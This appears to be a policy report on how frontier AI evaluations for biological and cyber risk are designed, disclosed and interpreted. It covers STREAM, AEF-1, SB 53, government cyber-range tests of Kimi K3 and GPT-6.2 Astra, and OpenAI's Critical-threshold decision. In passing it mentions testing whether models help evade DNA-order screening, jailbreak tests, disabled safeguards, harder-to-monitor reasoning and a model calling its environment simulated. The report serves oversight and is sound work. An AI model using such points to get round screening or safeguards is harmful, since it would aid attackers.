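Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials to choose from. A real attacker would first have to acquire these without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a working laboratory. The trial also did not cover producing a dangerous agent in quantity or using it to cause harm.

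The planning trials include some of these steps, but only on paper. A plan can name a supplier, for example, but only trying to buy from that supplier would show whether it would sell. Some developers also test whether a model could help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio reports that an answer from a helpful-only version of Astra was the first it had seen earn full marks on such a test, but its experts were unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

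Leaving out these steps makes an attack look easier than it is, but other features of the trials make it look harder. Active Site's participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help. A committed attacker could take a year, enrol in a course or recruit a trained biologist. Uplift for that biologist might matter more than uplift for a novice, because someone who already has most of the skills may need help with only one or two steps. Neither the Active Site trial nor the two pilots measured uplift for trained biologists, because all their participants were novices or did only basic work.

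### How quickly a trial ages

According to the report on the Los Alamos pilot, these studies can take months to plan and run. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. The models changed even during the trial, with GPT-5 arriving in its final weeks. RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest with an agent on 25 June, so judgements of what novices could do based on the first report were out of date four weeks later.

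Findings of little or no uplift go out of date fastest, because the next model may help people more. If a study found large uplift, a better model can probably help people at least as much, unless its safeguards stop them. A 2023 experiment found no significant difference between biological attack plans that people wrote with and without AI, but by 2025 Anthropic was seeing much better plans from people who had Claude.

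Written tests are quicker to run but go out of date. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models rapidly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. In September 2026, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people and develop new ones with outside groups.

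Researchers can test a new model without repeating a whole trial. RAND's retest shows that they can run a new agent on old cyber challenges in an afternoon. In biology, they could first test a new model on the questions that earlier models got wrong, such as which materials the genetic engineering task required. If it answered those correctly, the main reason for novices' failures in 2025 might no longer apply, and another laboratory trial of that one task would be worth paying for.

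## What standards and laws require, and what reports disclose

Readers can take a test's conditions into account only if the report states them. The most detailed reporting standards are voluntary, and the laws mostly require developers to provide summaries. As a result, even careful reports leave out conditions that could change how readers interpret the score.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. McCaslin and colleagues clarified the wording after five people used a near-final version to score two real reports.

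The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model, what the model scored, what they compared it with, and what they concluded. A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for giving more. The information must be in the report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced the benchmark earns nothing. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test completely.

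Here is how STREAM treats the conditions that most affect a result:

| Condition | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, and whether any matched the released one | An estimate of the difference in capability, if none matched |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard the testers tried, and how far refusals affected the test |
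| Scaffold and tools | Prompting, tools and any scaffold | The same in much more detail |
| Token budget | Not required | The limit on tokens or time |
| Attempts | Whether the score takes the best of several answers | The number of runs as well |
| Starting access | No criterion of its own | No criterion of its own |
| Active defenders | No criterion of its own | No criterion of its own |
| Chaining | The number of subtasks | How testers judged success |
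| Human help during a run | No criterion of its own | No criterion of its own |

A report could therefore meet every minimum requirement without stating a token budget. The budget can determine whether a model finishes a long task, so someone using STREAM to check a report should treat the budget as essential.

STREAM would cover starting access and the presence of defenders only indirectly. For tests of agents, it calls for a high-level description of the environment, which might include them. To earn full credit for explaining a test's relevance, a report must also note any major differences between the test and the real world. A strict grader could mark down a cyber report for omitting that nobody was defending the network, but another grader might not think to check. The number of subtasks doesn't show how many attempts reached each step or where they failed.

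These gaps are understandable in a standard for biology benchmarks, most of which have no network to defend. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. An extension would need separate criteria for starting access, defenders, steps and human help.

Another criterion covers whether testers varied the conditions and how the results changed. In STREAM's worked example, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with extra scaffolding. It scores 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the testers count the best of five answers. The last comparison changes two things at once, so readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the budget.

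STREAM also asks developers to report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. A developer that sets the threshold afterwards can put it just above the model's score.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse.

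For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the scores. All three had helped write STREAM, so the exercise doesn't show whether outsiders would apply the standard the same way.

Gemini's report at least partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, Claude 4's met at most 11 of 23, and o3's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Of the 23 criteria that applied across the three reports, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including 8 that were fully met. No report even partly met the other 7. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of specific findings that would prove its conclusions wrong.

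Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test. Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Each company could have improved its report by including both.

The virology test also shows how a missing explanation can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader who didn't know that scores in the easier format might have reached their ceiling could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems.

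Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favoured the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, most readers would judge the risk quite differently if they were told that the model was about as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than Google's last model.

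These results describe reporting in spring 2025, and some reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives cut-offs for its biology tests, the number of experts behind several of them, and scores with refusals counted two ways.

### AEF-1 and outside evaluators

STREAM covers what a report should contain, while AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published AEF-1 in December 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

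SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, groups the standard's requirements into access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. To meet them, SecureBio asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses the scaffolds, tools and settings it used, which versions it could test, and for how long. It also discloses when limited access could have affected its judgement of the risk.

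These disclosures cover most of how a model was set up. SecureBio's summary doesn't mention starting access, active defenders or results for each step. These details matter more for a cyber range than for SecureBio's biology tests, so a cyber evaluator following AEF-1 should add them.

An evaluator's independence can affect the score as well as how much readers trust it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back might put less effort into elicitation, and the resulting low score would make the model look less dangerous.

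Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses many conflicts of interest. For example, its question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor leaves out people who have recently left the company, finished consulting for it or received a job offer from it. The journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding.

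One of Bak-Coleman's cases is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate, but one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. The case doesn't show that the assessment was biased, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks, which were relevant. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix that.

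In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The letter also calls for openness about the evaluators' methods, findings, access and terms, and for companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. Those disagreements would be especially useful when two teams tested the same model with different scaffolds or budgets.

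### What the law requires

The main official rules and guidance differ in how much detail they ask for and who sees it:

| Rule or guidance | Status | Test conditions it asks about | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | How developers ran and scored tests and elicited the model | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
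| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | None by name; asks for summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | None by name; largely follows California's approach | The public, with redactions |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary guidance, released as a draft in January 2026 | Settings for automated benchmarks, including scaffolding | Whoever receives the evaluator's report |

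The EU Code comes closest to asking developers to report the conditions of a test. Under the Code, developers should match the elicitation a realistic attacker could achieve, for example through scaffolding, tools and extra computation. If that attacker could use 50 million tokens, a test that stopped at 2 million would be hard to justify. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and developers have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't make clear what that means in practice.

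SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its results by the time it releases a new frontier model, but it doesn't list the conditions that a summary must include. "Heron 2 took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts" might count as a summary, even though it omits that the testers supplied a login and that the network had no defenders. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leaving out a major precondition could arguably break that rule.

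A developer that redacts information under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows. It sends risk summaries for models used only inside the company to the state's emergency services office rather than publishing them. The RAISE Act differs mainly in its deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53.

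Government institutes have also begun to agree on good practice. NAAIMES (2026), an international network whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, has written guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance leaves out tests of agents and refers readers to NIST's document for setting up scaffolds and sandboxes. Official guidance therefore gives cyber evaluators the least help with agent tests, where they need it most because starting access, defenders and chaining matter most in those tests.

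### What two government cyber assessments disclose

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a few days before its planned open-weight release. Their joint assessment, which NIST published, covers ExploitBench and The Last Ones. This table sets both tests beside AISI's later test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range:

| Field | Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
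|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Not stated | Not stated | Standard security-testing tools; no internet access |
| Budget | Not stated | 100 million tokens per attempt | Median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 |
| Attempts | One result for each of 41 flaws | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguards | The model's own, which did not stop it | The model's own, which did not stop it | Cyber safeguards disabled |
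| Starting access | A known flaw | Initial network access | A machine on the network but no login; a router error exposed internal services |
| Defences | Not stated | No defenders, defensive tools or penalty for alerts | Automatic endpoint protection; no security team |
| Chain | Number of flaws on which the model reached each milestone | Average of 17 steps out of 32; one complete attack | Complete attack in every run; no planted route |
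| Human help | Not stated | None; the model worked autonomously | None |

Some of the missing ExploitBench details are in the benchmark's own paper, but a reader can't be sure that the institutes used its standard settings. Those details would not count under STREAM's single-document rule.

The assessment explains the limits of The Last Ones range right after giving the result. It says that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". A journalist who quoted only that sentence would still include most of the important preconditions. The number of attempts also matters, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

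The assessment puts Kimi K3 well behind the best US models, which averaged 28.5 steps on the same range. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards that the public versions of those US models have. Testing without them makes sense for comparing capability, but it doesn't show which model would be most useful to a given attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so someone who couldn't get past the safeguards on a stronger US model might have got more help from Kimi K3.

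The institutes also report Kimi K3's overall cyber capability with a wider margin of error than other models'. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and the overall estimate rests on ExploitBench alone. A model could be better or worse at other cyber tasks than at developing browser exploits. AISI planned to run Kimi K3 on its narrower cyber tasks once the weights were public. It states the main limits of those tests in one line under the graph: 70 tasks, five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

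An assessment of one version may not apply to the next. On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To check this, testers would need to run both versions under the same conditions. They should also try to restore the capabilities through further training, because Moonshot plans to release the weights and users could try the same thing.

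Developers' reports can include details that outside testers don't have, such as the limits OpenAI set on its experts' help in the browser attack, or the fact that Anthropic removed Firefox's sandbox. These details change how readers should interpret the results, and disclosing them doesn't give attackers a method.

### Withholding details that could help attackers

A test report that named an unpatched flaw or explained how to get round a model's safeguards would create an information hazard, because those details could help someone cause harm. A report creates an attention hazard, which is less direct, when it draws attackers to a possibility they might otherwise have ignored.

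The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biology tests. The forum is an industry body, and the proposal reflects early thinking among its member companies:

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations |
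| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, scaffolding and extra training |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The tier can change with the result. For example, a model's name is normally public, but a developer might withhold it if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately.

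Scaffolding is the hardest detail to decide whether to publish. The Frontier Model Forum puts it in the second tier but notes that many experts wanted it to be public. A detailed description of a scaffold may help an attacker get more from a model, but without any description readers can't judge how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. As a compromise, the forum suggests developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation and the general approach, such as giving the model tools. Hours alone are a poor measure of quality, so a developer should also report whether the scaffold improved the score and by how much.

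STREAM asks for more detail than that but lets developers withhold anything sensitive. To keep full credit, a developer has to show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement would be most useful if it specified what the body checked, because "AISI reviewed our elicitation" could mean that AISI read a two-page description or that it reran the test.

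Canada's innovation department starts from openness. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximising transparency by default, partly so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and repeat it where feasible. The two positions are closer than they sound, because most of the conditions that change a result would be of little use to an attacker:

| Condition | Usually safe to publish | May need withholding |
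|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Which ones were on | Methods that defeat them |
| Scaffold | Types of tool, number of agents, internet access | Prompts or code that greatly improve harmful performance |
| Budget and attempts | Token limit, cost and number of runs | Rarely anything |
| Starting access | The kind of account, and whether testers supplied source code or a flaw | Working credentials or details of an unpatched flaw |
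| Defences | Which controls were on and whether anyone responded | Weaknesses in a real organisation's network |
| Chain | Number of steps and how many attempts passed each | The technique for each step |
| Human help | When it came and how much there was | The expert's advice, if it is hazardous |

In cybersecurity, it is usually better to publish the cost of an attack even when it is low, although the news that a model took over a network for $168 might encourage someone to try. Attackers can find out what a model costs by using it, but many defenders will never run such a test and need the figure to decide how urgently to act. The argument is weaker in biology, where an attacker can't test a model's advice so cheaply and defences such as new vaccines take much longer to put in place.

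Developers may also withhold embarrassing or commercially valuable details. To guard against this, SecureBio does not let developers remove unfavourable findings. When it redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. A reader can accept a missing pathogen name fairly easily, but should be much more cautious if the evidence that the testers tried hard enough is missing.

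For the same reason, some experts that the Frontier Model Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The details of a failed test are also usually less useful to an attacker than those of a successful one. When a model succeeds, the developer can often report the result and its preconditions without revealing the method.

Some information also becomes safer to share with time. The forum suggests sharing a model's weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Similarly, OpenAI could name the browser and operating system that Astra attacked once most users have installed the fixes. Outside researchers could then check how well protected those products had been.

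## Writing a result that supports a decision

A developer can disclose every condition of a test and still leave readers unsure what to do about the result. Readers have to connect it to a choice, such as whether to delay a model or pay for a security team. OpenAI faced such a choice over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when its evidence was still incomplete.

### The Critical threshold and the Astra decision

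OpenAI wrote the rule it applied to Astra more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or it can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from beginning to end. The threshold has several preconditions built into it, and OpenAI's published evidence on Astra fits some of them better than others:

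| Wording of the threshold | What it requires | OpenAI's evidence by September |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | The model may use tools | Research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents |
| "all severity levels" | Exploits for flaws of every level of seriousness | The newer exploit test covered only high-severity flaws |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Success against more than a few well-protected targets | Attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system |
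| "without human intervention" | Nobody steers the model | Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | The model plans the attack itself | A goal, but also source code and working copies of the software |

Two products are weak public evidence for "many". However, a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and AISI later judged that its Zero Energy results supported the second. The lower threshold, High, includes attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The levels therefore differ partly in how well protected the target is, and a result that leaves out the target's defences can't show which level a model has reached.

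On 7 August, after a few days of strong test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. This described the state of the evidence, but it could have meant a 10% or a 90% chance that Astra met the threshold. Readers would have learned much more from a rough probability or a note on which part of the threshold was in doubt.

OpenAI acted without waiting to be certain. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened network and tool access, monitored all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports some of the consequences. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and monitoring used extra computation equal to roughly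 20% of the computation it covered. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to these decisions, so the Astra result doesn't fully account for these consequences.

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it continued some Astra work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether a "cannot rule out" finding triggers the halt and whether the new controls met the Critical standard. A threshold would be easier to apply if the developer also stated in advance how it would act on inconclusive evidence.

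By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The decision to release relied on separate evidence about safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens another safeguard.

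OpenAI's public explanation of the threshold is easier to read than the original, but it changes some of the conditions. It describes a model that, "with the right tools and access", can exploit many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to guide half the steps would fit that description but would not meet the original wording, "without human intervention". "Access" could mean source code, a network connection or an administrator's password, which differ greatly in how hard they are for an attacker to get.

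### What headlines kept and lost

Some coverage reported OpenAI's uncertainty as a finding. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (10 August 2026) states that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing". OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. Three weeks later, OpenAI did conclude that Astra had these abilities, but a reader in August would have wrongly thought the question was already settled.

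Headlines about AISI's cyber ranges left out other conditions. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the success rate on the range The Last Ones but doesn't mention that the network was simulated and undefended, or that the model started with access to it. A reader new to the subject might also think that Claude had hacked AISI itself.

The fastest Zero Energy run attracted the most attention. Both Constantin's headline and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) give the time from the fastest of 12 runs, although the median was 15.4 hours. EconoTimes described 12 attempts at one test as "All 12 Tests", which makes the evidence seem broader than it was. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) is accurate, since the Astra models solved the range the first time AISI used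 it, but it leaves out every condition.

Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) has the most misleading headline of the group, which translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." The summary below it identifies the target as a test range, but someone who saw only the headline could think an AI had broken through real national defences. The headline also compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, a problem Thesis9 points out in similar coverage. A fair comparison would use the time a human team would need to break in.

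Even an accurate caveat can make an incident seem less serious than it was. Anthropic's first account of its models' attacks on real systems did this by noting that Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. The transcripts did show Claude saying so, but the company later found that this belief was biased.

A caveat about missing evidence is especially easy to misuse. When AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, it meant it had not tested this. Someone who wanted reassurance could take this to mean that the model had failed.

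The NCSC's reaction to Zero Energy shows why it helps to know which evidence supports which advice. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Zero Energy provides little support for the advice to expose less, because a router error let the models skip the outward-facing machines. But the NCSC had other evidence. A week earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. The advice would therefore still be sound if AISI reran Zero Energy without the router error and got a lower success rate.

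### A short reporting form

The form below is a synthesis of the evidence on each condition, not an existing standard. It is short enough for one page and has nine fields. The example is an invented test of Heron 3, the successor to Heron 2, in which the model had to complete 12 steps to take over a simulated company network:

| Field | Entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Outcome and rate | Took control of the network in 6 of 20 attempts (30%; 95% interval 15% to 52%) |
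| Set-up | Version of 3 November 2026, trained not to refuse and with classifiers off; general-purpose scaffold with standard security tools; 50 million tokens per attempt; $3,000 for all 20 attempts |
| Starting access | An employee's login, which the testers supplied |
| Environment | 40 machines with October's patches; automatic endpoint protection; no security team; no internet access for the model |
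| Chain | 18 attempts passed step 4, 12 passed step 8, 6 passed step 9, and the same 6 passed step 12 |
| Human help | None in the 6 successes. Testers later gave a hint in 4 of the attempts that had failed at step 9, and 3 then finished; the rate excludes these |
| Direction of each bias | Too high for attackers without a login and for monitored networks; too low for attackers with internet access or more tokens |
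| Conditions not tested | Getting the login; getting past the public version's safeguards; cloud systems; recovery from backups |
| What would change the conclusion | Live defenders stopping nearly every attempt; a reliable way round the public safeguards; an open-weight model that matches Heron 3 |

Testers can often estimate the size of a bias as well as its direction. Suppose five of Heron 3's 14 failed attempts ran out of tokens. If all five would have succeeded with a larger budget, the success rate would have been 11 out of 20, or 55%, instead of the measured 30%. The token limit could therefore have nearly halved the measured rate, but the model would still have failed at least nine attempts without it.

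The testers can also roughly estimate how much a security team would have lowered the success rate. Suppose experienced defenders read the alerts afterwards and judge that they would have stopped four of the six successful attempts. That leaves two successes in 20, or 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 30%. This estimate is less reliable than one from a live exercise, but it's far more useful to a company with a security team than just stating that nobody defended the network.

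The last field makes it easier to revise the conclusion later. It should name observable events, because "further research may change these findings" is true of every test. The testers should fill it in before they know how the result will be received, when they have less reason to defend their public statements.

### Three summaries of the same test

A headline writer who had the completed form could still overstate the result:

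> Heron 3 can take over company networks by itself for $120, and it succeeds almost half the time.

"Almost half" includes the three attempts that needed a hint, which contradicts "by itself". If $120 was the median cost of a successful attempt, it leaves out what the testers spent on failed attempts. The $3,000 total comes to $500 per success. The summary also doesn't mention that a login was supplied, that safeguards were missing or that there was no security team, each of which would matter to most readers.

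Someone who wanted to dismiss the result could use the same form:

> Heron 3 failed 14 of 20 attempts on an artificial network, even though testers had supplied a password, switched off its safeguards and left the network unguarded. The test has no bearing on real organisations.

The facts in the first sentence are correct, but the second sentence doesn't follow from them, because criminals can buy logins and some organisations respond to intruders no better than if their networks were unguarded. The summary also treats a 30% success rate as a failure, although an attacker with many possible targets could do a lot of damage at that rate.

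An accurate summary is longer than the first one, but still short enough to open a news story:

> With its safeguards off and an employee's login supplied, Heron 3 took over a simulated company network without human help in 6 of 20 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and security staff who read the alerts afterwards thought they would have stopped four of the six takeovers. The test does not show how often an attacker could get a login or get past the public version's safeguards. An attacker who managed both could threaten companies that do not monitor their networks.

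Headlines show what editors wrote, but readers may take more or less from them. Before publishing a summary, an institute could show it to a few outsiders and ask what they would do next. If an IT manager concluded that any Heron 3 subscriber could break into their company, the institute would need to rewrite the summary, even if every sentence was accurate.

### What a developer, a regulator and a defender should do

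Heron 3's developer shouldn't conclude from this test that the model meets a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, because the model took over only one network, which nobody was guarding. But the developer can't rule that out, and it doesn't yet know whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Before release, it should pay skilled people to try to get past them. It should also protect the model's files from theft, since a thief could run the model without the outer safeguards and might be able to train away its refusals.

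A regulator should check that the developer's public summary mentions the login and the missing safeguards. It could also ask for a repeat test with live defenders and a larger token budget. It should not treat 30% as the share of companies that Heron 3 could break into, because the test covered one network and assumed the attacker already had a login.

A network defender should start with the environment and chain fields. A company without a security team resembles the test network on the most important condition. If the ninth step was getting past a separate login check on the central server, then that check stopped half of the attempts that reached it, and a company without one might want to add it. The defender doesn't need to know whether Heron 3 meets its developer's threshold.

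These decisions differ because the costs and the losses differ. A precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in the chance of harm × loss from the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance that someone with a stolen login and a model like Heron 3 will attack it this year, and a successful attack would cost it $4 million. New login checks would halve the chance of an attack with a stolen login. Based on the defenders' review of the alerts, round-the-clock monitoring would cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

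The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its safeguards have a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, another month of testing would have a 50% chance of finding and fixing it. If the flaw remained, attackers would use it in 500 extra attacks on similar companies, each starting with a stolen login.

| Precaution | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company adds login checks | 5% × 1/2 × 30% × $4 million = $30,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
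| The company pays for monitoring | 5% × (30% − 10%) × $4 million = $40,000 | $150,000 | Not for this threat alone |
| The developer delays release by a month | 10% × 1/2 × 500 × 30% × $4 million = $30 million | $20 million | Yes |

The same 30% justifies two of the precautions but not the third, monitoring. Monitoring would prevent slightly more loss than the login checks, but it costs ten times as much. It might still be worth buying because it also protects against other attacks.

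The developer would pay the $20 million for the delay, but most of the benefit would go to the companies, which would avoid the $30 million in losses. A developer that counted only its own costs might therefore release the model immediately. This is a good argument for letting a regulator require the extra testing.

Overstating the success rate as 45% would change none of the three answers. A reader who believed the understated summary and put the chance of success near zero would reject all three precautions. In this example, understating the result does more harm, but that depends on the costs. If the login checks cost $40,000, only the overstated figure would make them seem worthwhile.

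The width of the interval matters too. At 15%, the bottom of Heron 3's range, the login checks would only break even, and the delay would cost $20 million but prevent only $15 million of losses. The developer could narrow the interval by making 80 more attempts for about $12,000. If these also succeeded 30% of the time, the new interval would be 22% to 40%. The delay would be worthwhile throughout that range, because it breaks even at 20%.

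OpenAI's decision to act in August is easier to understand in these terms. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the possible loss is $200 billion, reducing its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $20 million, even if the model probably doesn't meet the threshold. The same reduction wouldn't justify a delay that cost $1 billion. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, so calculations like this are better for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a final answer.

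### Whether caveats bury the finding

One objection to reporting so many conditions is that readers will lose sight of the result. AISI's technical report on Zero Energy has a long list of caveats, which Zorz notes include the narrow goal, the date of the patches, and the absence of the old, disorganised systems found in many real companies. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Someone who had to read all this first might give up before learning that two models had solved the range in every completed run.

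The remedy is to start the opening summary with the result and include only the conditions whose removal would change what the intended reader does. A company deciding whether to strengthen its login checks needs to know that the login was supplied. It usually doesn't need the date of the patches, so that can stay in the form, where specialists will look for it.

Conditions are also harder to omit when they are in the same sentence as the result. AISI's April conclusion about Mythos Preview stated the result, the weak defences and the initial access in one sentence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes that sentence in full, so its readers learned the conditions along with the result. If AISI had put the conditions three paragraphs later, a journalist could easily have cut them.

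Shorter wording isn't always clearer, though. OpenAI's "with the right tools and access" is short but doesn't specify the tools or access. "Given the software's source code" is just as short and would give a defender much more information about the browser test.

### When the conditions go out of date

Another objection is that conditions change too quickly to be worth recording. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin, and published the result on 1 December. By then OpenAI had launched the model with tighter safeguards. AISI had also expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

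The threat to defenders changed just as quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software patches since June. Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A company that had used the September report to estimate its chance of being attacked would have needed a new estimate by the end of November.

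But a result with dated conditions is easier to update than one without them. If someone released an open-weight model as capable as Heron 3, the safeguards on the original would matter much less, and delaying its release would no longer achieve much. The findings about the login and the missing security team would still be useful. A reader who had only the 30% figure could not tell which parts of the result still applied.

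The company could also work out in advance when to reconsider. If the chance of an attack rose from 5% to about 19%, monitoring would prevent $150,000 of expected loss, enough to cover its cost. The company could therefore turn down monitoring now and review the decision whenever a comparable open-weight model appeared or the NCSC reported another rise in attacks.
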